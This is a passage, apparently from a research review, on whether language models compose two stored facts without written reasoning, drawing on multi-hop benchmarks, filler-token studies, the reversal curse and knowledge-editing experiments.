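A margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 738 patches, and with only 50 patches the margin is about 19 points. These figures assume that researchers choose the number of patches in advance. Asiaee also provides wider intervals that remain valid if researchers check results as they go and stop when they like. Every such guarantee applies only to a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, so even a narrow interval computed from famous cities doesn't apply to obscure ones.

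### Choosing interventions that separate rival models

Researchers can look for patches on which rival explanations predict different results, instead of running more patches of the same kind. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turn this into a procedure in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They list candidate models, choose an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results, run it on the real system, and discard the candidates whose predictions were wrong. They repeat this until no permitted intervention within a chosen resource limit can separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the original list, all the remaining candidates must match its predictions for every such intervention, including those that nobody ran.

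For the Dallas question, the list of candidates might contain relay, a restricted table and shared facts. The three-value test would check for relay, and a knowledge edit to the capital of Texas could then distinguish between the other two. Any candidates that remain might still differ, but only in ways that the permitted interventions could not reveal.

So far, the evidence for this method comes from image classifiers. Khanzadeh and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink correlated with the size of the digit, so a network could use either shape or colour to classify them. The networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to issue a certificate, and the certificates were always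 correct when the list of models included the right one.

When the list of candidate models didn't include the network's actual mechanism, the certificates could be wrong without any warning. This happened when a network had a route around a unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of the faulty certificates. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a bypass like this, a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin", so its list of candidates would have to include mixtures of composition and direct lookup as well as pure versions of each.

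## Two-hop benchmarks that rule out memorized answers

Researchers can also rule out some explanations of a model's behavior from its answers alone. If a model answers a two-hop question whose answer never appeared in its training text, it must have worked out the answer from something else rather than recalled it. Collecting this evidence requires only carefully chosen questions, so outsiders can do it even for commercial models whose hidden states they can't see.

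### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

Early work of this kind measured failure. Press and colleagues (2022) gave two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts to models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They introduced the compositionality gap mentioned earlier:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both single facts right}}.$$

If a model can recall both facts needed for each of 80 questions but answers only 48 of those questions correctly, its gap is 32/80, or 40%. Larger GPT-3 models recalled more facts, but the gap did not shrink. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap persists in newer models.

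Models often fail questions that require combining facts, even when the questions are very easy and they know the individual facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three current models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions about famous subjects, such as the capital of Hamlet's country. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 questions correctly. In *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of longer chains, models that had to reply directly correctly answered only about 60% of the questions for which they knew every fact.

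The small models' typical mistake was to answer "Denmark", the bridge entity, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This mistake can be more informative than a right answer, because a model that completed only the first hop would make it, while direct lookup wouldn't particularly favor "Denmark". However, a simple association between Hamlet and Denmark could also produce it.

### Being right without the bridge entity

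A model has at least two ways to answer the remaining questions correctly without using the bridge entity, so its correct answers don't necessarily show composition.

One shortcut is **co-occurrence**. If the head entity and the answer often appear in the same training documents, as Dallas and Austin do, the model can learn to go straight from one to the other. The other shortcut is **guessing** a frequent answer. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so a model could ignore the actress and still be right. It could also link her directly to the United States, since she is American.

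That question comes from a stricter benchmark that Yang and several colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025. They excluded test questions whose head entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Companies rarely publish their training text, so the researchers searched public document collections instead. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or by matching part of a name, such as which city the University of Chicago is in.

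On the remaining questions they measured latent composability, the share that a model answers without written steps when it knows both single facts. This is one minus the compositionality gap, computed on questions where success is harder to fake:

$$\text{latent composability} = P(\text{two-hop right} \mid \text{both single facts right}).$$

The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but about 5% when it was a year. Models did much better overall when they wrote out their reasoning. The bridge entity also showed up more often in hidden states on question types with high composability.

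An average over all these questions would not describe either type well. Texas is more like a country than a year, so the Dallas experiment probably used a kind of bridge entity that models handle unusually well. One possible reason is that training text uses facts about places as second hops more often than facts about years, which would be consistent with the restricted tables that small models learn.

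Filtering also has limits, because a pair of entities that is missing from public documents may still appear in a company's private data. And direct lookup doesn't always need co-occurrence. The fixed shifts in Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiments suggest that a general mapping from inputs to answers could carry over to an input that never appeared beside its answer.

### Invented facts in large models

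Researchers can invent facts to avoid uncertainty about what was in a model's training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* did this with four pretrained models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The researchers made up 693 chains of the form "Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing", and fine-tuned the models on questions about them in 30 different wordings.

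For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question, both with and without written steps, to encourage the models to learn to combine two facts. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. The models then had to answer two-hop questions about this second group, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

All four models recalled the single facts and did well when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without it, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, even the probabilities of the right answers were about the same as those of answers shuffled at random among the questions.

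The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, so that the computation would reach them in the right order. In the other, they added a training objective that rewarded representing the bridge entity at layer 10. Neither helped. The models learned to produce the bridge entity on training questions but not on new ones.

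The first remedy tested a simple version of the storage explanation. If facts were stored in random layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so bad ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%. The researchers instead suspect a format mismatch. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. Its state after the first hop may therefore be unsuitable for starting the second. The looped models described earlier support this idea, because their middle layers represented the bridge entity much as they would an ordinary input.

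### When one fact is real

The same models can do some latent reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact needed for each question. These facts were invented but involved real things, for example that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created that person's favorite language, which requires a real fact that the model already knew. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model answered about 20% correctly without written steps, well above the random baseline.

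The model knew over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones. If all its correct answers came from questions whose two facts it knew, it combined them in roughly 31% of those cases (0.20 / 0.65). The rate is modest, but no training document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the result is strong evidence of composition here, at least in the loose sense that includes separate cues.

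According to the paper's summary, models succeed as long as one of the two facts is natural. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the natural fact always came second. An invented second fact might well have failed, as it did in the models trained from scratch, which could use isolated facts much more easily as first hops than as second hops. This would explain why models succeed with one invented fact but fail with two. The model may have had many chances to use the creator of Scala as a second hop, but it did not have many with Hay's birthplace.

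Llama 3 8B also had some success when both invented facts always appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of composition than it may seem. The researchers point out that putting the facts together lets the model learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", which is the co-occurrence shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude. The experiment does show how much a little co-occurrence can change a score.

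A third setup placed the facts in the prompt, among ten unrelated chains, with no fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B again had some success, this time without having to retrieve the facts from its weights. But supplying the facts doesn't guarantee success. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last is a question about a birth year that follows from two of the others. Random guessing scores 33.3%.

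The models in that study had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens, and most stayed near this level. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. All the models scored at least 99.1% when a single sentence gave the answer and no background text was included. The facts weren't stored in the models, so storage in the wrong layers can't explain the failure. Llama 3 8B had as many parameters as the largest of these models but far more training, so the ability may appear only after more training.

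*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* warns that a model may succeed on real facts without two-hop reasoning, because it memorized the answer or the facts appeared together in its training data. A model may also fail on invented facts even though it can reason this way, because fine-tuning on a few hundred of them is very unlike the way models normally learn.

### Arbitrary pairings of real facts

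A benchmark can avoid both problems by combining facts that models learned in the normal way but that nobody would have written about together. Greenblatt's questions from January 2026 do this, including the earlier one about the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but there is no ordinary reason for a document to connect the two.

Most of the questions use a number as the bridge entity, such as an age, an atomic number or a state's count of representatives in Congress. The second fact might be the element with that number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of a prize in that year of the twentieth century. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which models probably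 treat almost as another name for Andrew Johnson.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Newer models weren't always better, since Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so ignorance of the facts wasn't its main difficulty.

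A related test shows that the hard part is making one lookup depend on another. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, 89% of the time. It was right only 36% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such facts. The two sets of facts differed slightly, but that can hardly explain so large a drop. Models trained from scratch also did better when they could look facts up in parallel than when they had to look them up in sequence.

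Hidden reasoning might have inflated the Gemini scores. Google offers no way to turn off the model's written reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer through an outside service, OpenRouter, and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. OpenRouter might sometimes have left out reasoning that the model wrote. Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. He limited responses to 20 tokens, which leaves little space for hidden steps, and the model did no better than chance on four-hop questions, where written reasoning should have helped. The procedure might also have lowered the scores by putting the model in an unfamiliar situation.

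The choice of facts also mattered. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A score for two-hop reasoning therefore always depends partly on which facts the test uses. Still, the bridge entities in these questions are mostly numbers, so Gemini 3 Pro's 60% suggests that whatever made years so hard for earlier models doesn't apply to numbers in general.

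### Why meaningless text helps

Filler tokens are irrelevant text, such as "1 2 3 4 5" or a row of dots, that researchers insert before the model answers. A 2023 study replaced commercial models' written reasoning with dots and saw no improvement, and a 2024 study found that small transformers could learn to use dots only with special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a 2025 post, Greenblatt found that newer models benefited without such training. Opus 4.5's score, for example, rose from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics.

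Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler also helped two large open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to give a particular letter in the name of an element or a city, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, India. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

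Because the filler is fixed in advance, it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, as written reasoning does. When a model writes "Texas", a result from its last layer becomes input to the first. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but at each position a layer can still read only what lower layers have produced. If the model first identifies Nevada in layer 15, adding more dots won't let it use a fact about Nevada that only layer 10 can retrieve.

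Extra positions might still help the model find the bridge entity in an earlier layer, or let it attempt the same retrieval several times. This fits what Brauer and colleagues saw when they read the hidden states of DeepSeek V3 as it solved systems of equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as without it, but were spread over many positions. A model that gains from filler may therefore already have been able to combine the facts, but needed the extra positions to do it reliably.

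### Longer chains in newer models

By September 2026, models had improved again at answering multi-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 such questions and told two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, to answer immediately. He ran each question at least 20 times on each model, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any run. GPT-6 Astra was never worse than GPT-5.6 Sol and often far better.

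Four of the questions are versions of the same one. The shortest starts from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The other three replace "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions of the city.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
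| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a guess will sometimes be right, and the 20% in the last row is weak evidence. But GPT-6 Astra can't have been giving a default answer, because its score fell as the chain grew. Subramani describes the study as unsystematic. He estimates GPT-6 Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

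He suspects that GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers, as looped transformers do, which would give it several chances to retrieve each fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, cautions that the claim about looping comes from a press report that may be wrong about the method. He adds that a larger model would also do more computation before each token. If the report is right, the result would match the experiments on small looped models.

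### Combining benchmarks with edits

If a model succeeds on arbitrary pairings, it is unlikely to be relying on memorized whole answers, and no edit is needed to show this. Replacing Texas with California can't show it alone, because the model may have memorized Austin as the answer for Dallas and also have a second route that responds to the edit. The model almost certainly has no memorized answer to the Tesla question.

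But the right answer doesn't show where or how the model combined the facts. The model might have looked up element 86 in the same store it uses for direct questions, or in a restricted table. It could also have used separate cues, with "86" supporting everything associated with that number and "element" supporting every element, so that the right answer gets support from both. Accuracy can't distinguish these computations, but an edit can at least show which internal states affect the answer.

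A low score is even harder to interpret, because a model may be able to combine available facts but fail to retrieve one when it needs it. Llama 3 8B could not combine two invented facts stored in its weights, but it could sometimes combine them when they were in the prompt. Biran and colleagues corrected many wrong answers just by moving a hidden state to an earlier layer.

The two methods work best when applied to the same questions. Brauer and colleagues came close to doing this with additions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. They copied the model's stored attention data for 100 dots from a donor question into a recipient question. The donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time, so the dots carried information that affected the output.

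It isn't clear whether the dots carried the age from the donor question, which the model then added to 93, or the finished sum, because the donor and recipient always had the same number to add. Giving the donor a different number would turn this into a three-value test. Mozart died at 35, so the recipient's original answer is 128. If the donor question is Tesla's age at death plus 10, a model that relays the finished sum would answer 96, while a model that recombines would add 86 to 93 and answer 179.

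## The reversal curse and edits to stored facts

A knowledge edit is the natural way to test whether a model that needs the capital of Texas as a second hop uses the same stored fact that answers "What is the capital of Texas?" Researchers can change that one fact and see which other answers change with it, whereas patches and benchmarks provide little evidence on this question. The results of an edit are easy to misread, though, because a model can often use a stored fact in one direction but not the other.

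### Facts that work in one direction

A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

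| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% partly reflects the scoring, since an exact match is harder for a description than for a name. The zeros are more striking because, after learning the name-first facts, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name when it saw the description. But GPT-3 models of every size could reverse a fact almost perfectly when the researchers put it in the prompt, so the models could make the inference, but not with facts stored in their weights.

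Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent instead, it named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 had already named the parent in all 1,573 pairs, so the gap is wider than the two percentages suggest. This result is harder to interpret than the first experiment's, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

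Newer models do much better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among the facts it could complete in their original context, GPT-5 without written reasoning recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

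Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association both ways but fail to recall it. The multiple-choice result doesn't quite show this, because a model can answer using only the forward fact. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, it can recall where each band first played and pick the match. When it reasons in writing, it can do the same with candidates it thinks of itself. Training text that states many facts in both orders probably also helps explain the smaller gap in ordinary answers.

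### Why the way back is missing

Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation. Training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, so it changes how the model processes A, but it doesn't reward the model for predicting A after B.

Another possibility was that models don't understand how relations such as "father" and "son" fit together. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations by training small models on invented families. For some families, the text said that A is the father of B but never that B is the son of A. The models could still learn to answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time. Answering this takes some grasp of how the two relations fit together, but the question still goes from A to B. Performance dropped substantially when the question went from B to A, and training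 on both orders largely removed the problem. So the order of the names in the training text seems to matter more than the logic of the relation.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the reversal curse to how models represent the people and things in a fact. They gave a standard transformer one fixed vector for each entity, so it didn't have to read or write names, and trained it on many facts in both directions and others in only one. It learned to reverse the one-way facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. When each entity instead had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy on the reversed facts was 0.0%.

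They blame two things. One is inconsistency. A model builds its representation of a person it has just read about in the lower layers, and its representation of a person it is about to name in the upper layers, and the two needn't match. The other is entanglement, which comes from names that share parts. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the activations in the MLP that produce them. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$ changes $a$ by

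$$\Delta a = -\eta\left(\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + \alpha^{\top}\beta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right).$$

The second term is unwanted because, if the activations for Tom Smith and Tom Stone overlap, whatever the model learns about one also changes its representation of the other.

When Wang and Sun trained a model to predict representations instead of words, it could reverse many of the facts, and adding memory layers that keep entities apart helped further. They acknowledge that this depended on knowing in advance where the representations would be. The first cause they propose closely resembles the format mismatch that may stop models from using invented facts as second hops.

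### One fact or two

Most remedies train the model in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left intact. Other researchers changed the training objective so that the model fills in gaps using the words on both sides. GLM, a model of this kind, scored about 80% on one task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), while Llama scored 0%.

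Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence suggesting that models that can use a fact in both directions store it as two separate facts. Training models to restore hidden words let them reverse between 17% and 100% of the test facts on three benchmarks. When the first entity of a fact was never hidden, so that the models never had to predict it, the scores all fell to 0%. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't reliably tell the difference between those two states from the difference between the fact's state and those of certain other facts. The simplest reading is that the models had learned the reverse as a second entry, though a more complicated link between the two directions is still possible.

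One remedy adds no reversed facts at all. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements that are true by definition, such as "The name of Bob is Bob." A stripped-down version of their proof shows why this could help. Let the rows of a matrix be possible answers, Alice and Bob, and let the columns be the person in the question:

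$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-left 1 represents the fact that leads from Alice to her husband Bob. The 1s on the diagonal represent the identity statements, and $x$ is the missing step back from Bob to Alice. For the kind of one-layer model they study, gradient descent favours matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). For $x \leq 1$, that norm is $\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 1$, so training fills in the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that contains the forward fact has zeros everywhere else, so $x$ stays at 0.

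In a real model with a billion parameters, the plain identity statements didn't work, but a roundabout version did: "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." After training on 100 randomly paired couples, the model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly. It got nearly all of them right when names were one token long, and about 10% when they were three tokens long. It also tended to say, wrongly, that Bob's wife is Bob. The successes look like the substitution described earlier, in which the model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name and then assigns the same wife to both.

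### Chaining facts that only run forwards

None of this counts against composition. The Dallas question goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, both in the usual direction. A model could do this perfectly and still be unable to say which state has Austin as its capital. The reversal curse does undermine the idea that a model stores the statement "Austin is the capital of Texas" and can use it for any purpose. At least in the fine-tuning experiments, the model stores something closer to a one-way link from one thing to another.

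The reversal curse affects how researchers should choose questions. In "Who is the wife of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", the first hop runs backwards, from mother to son. A model might fail the question because of that hop alone, so researchers testing composition have to check each fact in the direction that the two-hop question needs. They also have to check that the reversed question is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid question. The reverse of "A is the parent of B" is "B is the child of A", so a model that only swapped the names would be wrong.

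### Moving the capital of Texas to Houston

Suppose researchers edit a model's weights so that it gives Houston as the capital of Texas. They then ask three questions:

1. What is the capital of Texas?
2. What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?
3. Which state has Houston as its capital?

If the edit worked at all, the answer to the first question is now Houston. The second question separates the rival computations.

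| Computation | Capital of Texas | Capital of the state containing Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | Houston | Austin |
| Restricted table | Houston | Austin |
| Shared facts | Houston | Houston |
| Separate cues | Houston | Houston, possibly with side effects |
| Relay | Houston | Whatever the earlier layers produce |

This is Davies's revision test applied to a model. Unlike the three-value test, it separates shared facts from a restricted table.

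A model that adds up separate cues would also answer Houston after the edit, but the edit would have to work by changing the cues. In the earlier example, Austin had 4 points and Houston had 2, all from "Texas", so the edit has to lift Houston above 4. If it raises Houston's support from "capital" to 3, Houston wins for Texas with 5 points and still loses to Sacramento for California, by 3 to 4. If it raises Houston's support from "Texas" to 5 instead, the model also names Houston, rather than the mockingbird, as the official bird of Texas. That error would reveal the second kind of edit, but the first kind could look just like an edit to a shared fact.

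The third question tests whether the edit also works in reverse, from the capital to the state. None of the five computations specifies whether a model also stores facts in reverse, so either result is compatible with all of them. Houston is also a poor choice for this question because a model could answer "Texas" just because Houston is in Texas. Making Lyon the capital would be a more informative test, since an unedited model should not associate Lyon with Texas.

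The Dallas question has a similar weakness. The edit trains the model to say "Houston" about Texas, and "Houston" is also the answer that would show the edit had spread, so a model that now says "Houston" too readily would pass. The best-known benchmark for edits has this problem too. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that in 1,852 cases of a 3,000-case version, the newly inserted fact already contains the final answer. Moving Dallas to California avoids the problem, because "Sacramento" appears nowhere in the edit. But that edit changes the first hop, so it can't show whether the second hop uses a shared fact. For the Houston edit, researchers need control questions whose answers should stay the same, such as one about the official bird of the state containing Dallas.

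### Edits that stay where they are

That benchmark, *MQuAKE* (2023), changes facts in a chain and asks questions that depend on the change. Its main counterfactual set has questions with two, three and four hops, and *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) notes that each case comes in three wordings. Another set uses changes that really happened. On that set, every editing method except ordinary fine-tuning changed the facts themselves almost perfectly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, but accuracy on the multi-hop questions dropped sharply from its level before the edits. Edited models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning.

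When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the second hop becomes a direct question, whose answer the edit was designed to change. This last result therefore shows that the new fact was often in the model and usable, but hard to retrieve during latent reasoning.

Two other benchmarks from 2023 found the same kind of limit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested a wider range of consequences, including facts that should stay the same, and reported that leading methods often fail to make consistent changes. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested edited facts in the reverse direction, and most methods did very badly. The reversal problem persists in newer designs. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) warns that even in models that can fill in missing words in any order, an edit fitted to the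 forward question may not take effect when the question is reversed.

Scores on these benchmarks aren't always comparable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried 100 edits from the ripple-effects benchmark, which scores an edit's consequences only if the edit itself passes a first check. Depending on the model and method, the scores covered between 18 and 99 edits, so a method that fails the check on hard edits may get an inflated average.

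### Shortcuts that survive an edit

An edit may fail to spread because the model never used the edited fact to answer the two-hop question. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the example of the continent that will host the next Olympic Games. A model might have learned "Asia" directly from its training text. If researchers then change the host country from Japan to France, the model may still answer "Asia".

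Researchers counted how often the head entity and the answer of each MQuAKE question appear together in Wikipedia. The pair appeared together at least once for more than two thirds of 3,000 questions, and over 10,000 times for some. An example is "Twitter" and "United States of America", from a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive. The researchers then applied three editing methods to GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Depending on the model and method, the edited model gave the right new answer to at least one of the three wordings of a question in only 9% to 23% of cases.

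Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of the failures to shortcuts, and these tended to involve pairs that often appear together. When they erased the neurons they identified as behind the shortcuts, such failures became much rarer. This is good evidence that direct lookup and edited facts can give conflicting answers in the same model. But this conflict explains only a minority of the failures. In five of the six combinations of model and method, the largest group was labelled "other".

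### A second copy in later layers

Some of the rest may come from facts that a model has learned twice. Editing methods usually change early or middle layers, which the model uses to answer direct questions. If the second hop uses a copy of the fact in a later layer, the edit will not change that copy.

Recent studies suggest that standard edits miss deeper layers that models use to answer multi-hop questions. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced 100 two-hop questions through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. In the early part of the network, MLPs in layers 0 to 10 mattered most, which fits earlier work on single facts. Standard methods usually edit these layers. The paper also found a cluster of MLP activity around layers 17 to 22, which it tentatively connects with composition. *ACE* (2025) argues that existing methods fail on multi-hop questions because they overlook both the deeper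 layers that hold the relevant facts and the layers that activate them.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes to fix this by writing the same edit into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th, so that each hop has a copy at the layer where it looks up the fact. If the model then answers the Dallas question in line with the edit, the original edit probably missed a copy. But this would be weak evidence that the model uses shared facts, since the researchers would have added the second copy themselves.

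### When edits do spread

Whether an edit spreads also depends on the model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 27 transformers on the same 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out every fact naming someone's father or mother. All the models learned their training data perfectly. The models trained with little weight decay couldn't work out the missing parents from facts about sons and daughters. With more weight decay, some models still failed and others succeeded almost every time.

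The researchers looked for a simple structure in the hidden states of both kinds of model. In the successful ones, a matrix $M_r$ for each relation $r$ could score whether a subject $s$ and an object $o$ belong together:

$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s.$$

Transposing the matrix for a relation gives a matrix for its inverse, so the matrix for "husband" also works for "wife" when transposed. Multiplying the matrices for two relations gives a matrix for the two in sequence, such as the husband of someone's mother. Both operations worked well in the middle layers of the successful models and poorly in the others.

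Kim and colleagues then edited individual facts to give a woman a different husband. The edit worked in both kinds of model. In the successful models, it usually also changed the answers about the new husband's wife and the children's father, but in the others it almost never did. The training data had contained every fact about these families, so the answers that changed in the successful models were ones they had been trained on directly. Across models, the strength of the matrix structure predicted how far edits spread, with an $r^2$ of 0.94.

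This shows that a transformer can store facts so that changing one changes what follows from it. The matrix structure may not be the cause, since stronger weight decay could have produced both the structure and this effect. The models were also small and trained only on tidy family relations, and the researchers leave open whether large language models have anything similar.

An edit that spreads to other facts isn't always a good sign either. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), edits reached related facts more often when the model's earlier training had tended to change those facts together. Edits also leaked more into facts that should have stayed fixed if those facts lay close to the edited one inside the model. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an edit can spread because two facts share weights,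 whether or not one follows from the other.

### Reading a failed edit

Suppose the model answers the direct question with Houston after the edit, but still names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Any of three things would produce this result: a shortcut, a second copy of the original fact, or a poor edit. Further questions can help distinguish them.

A model is unlikely to have a shortcut to Austin from a tiny Texan town that few people have written about, so its answer for the town should change to Houston even if its answer for Dallas doesn't. If the model uses a second copy of the fact, its answer for the town stays Austin too. A poor edit should show up in simpler tests, such as a reworded direct question or a two-hop question with written reasoning. The causes can also occur together, and a model that never combined the two facts has no two-step route for an edit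 to change. This is a concern for results from GPT-J and Llama 2, because models of that generation were bad at latent two-hop questions even before editing.

An edit is much easier to interpret if it does change the answers for Dallas, the obscure town and every other Texan city, but not the answers about birds or other states' capitals. That would be strong evidence that the model uses the same stored second-hop fact for all these cities, and stronger evidence than any number of swaps from Texas to California.

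### Where to look and where to edit

The idea behind ROME was to edit a fact where patching locates it. Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the layer where patching located a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit.

A patch shows where information matters during one run, but an edit only has to change the final answer. It can do that from an earlier layer, by altering what reaches the place the patch identified, or from a later one, by overriding that place's output. Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch using a different method of locating facts. The matrix structure in their successful models was clearest in layers 6 to 9, but edits spread best from layers 1 to 4. They suggest that an edit has to come while the model is still building its representation of a person, before other layers start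 to use it.

Suppose researchers find "Texas" at some layer by patching, but an edit to that layer's weights doesn't carry over to Dallas. The failed edit doesn't show that the patch was misleading. A successful edit somewhere else also doesn't show that the model normally stores the fact there.
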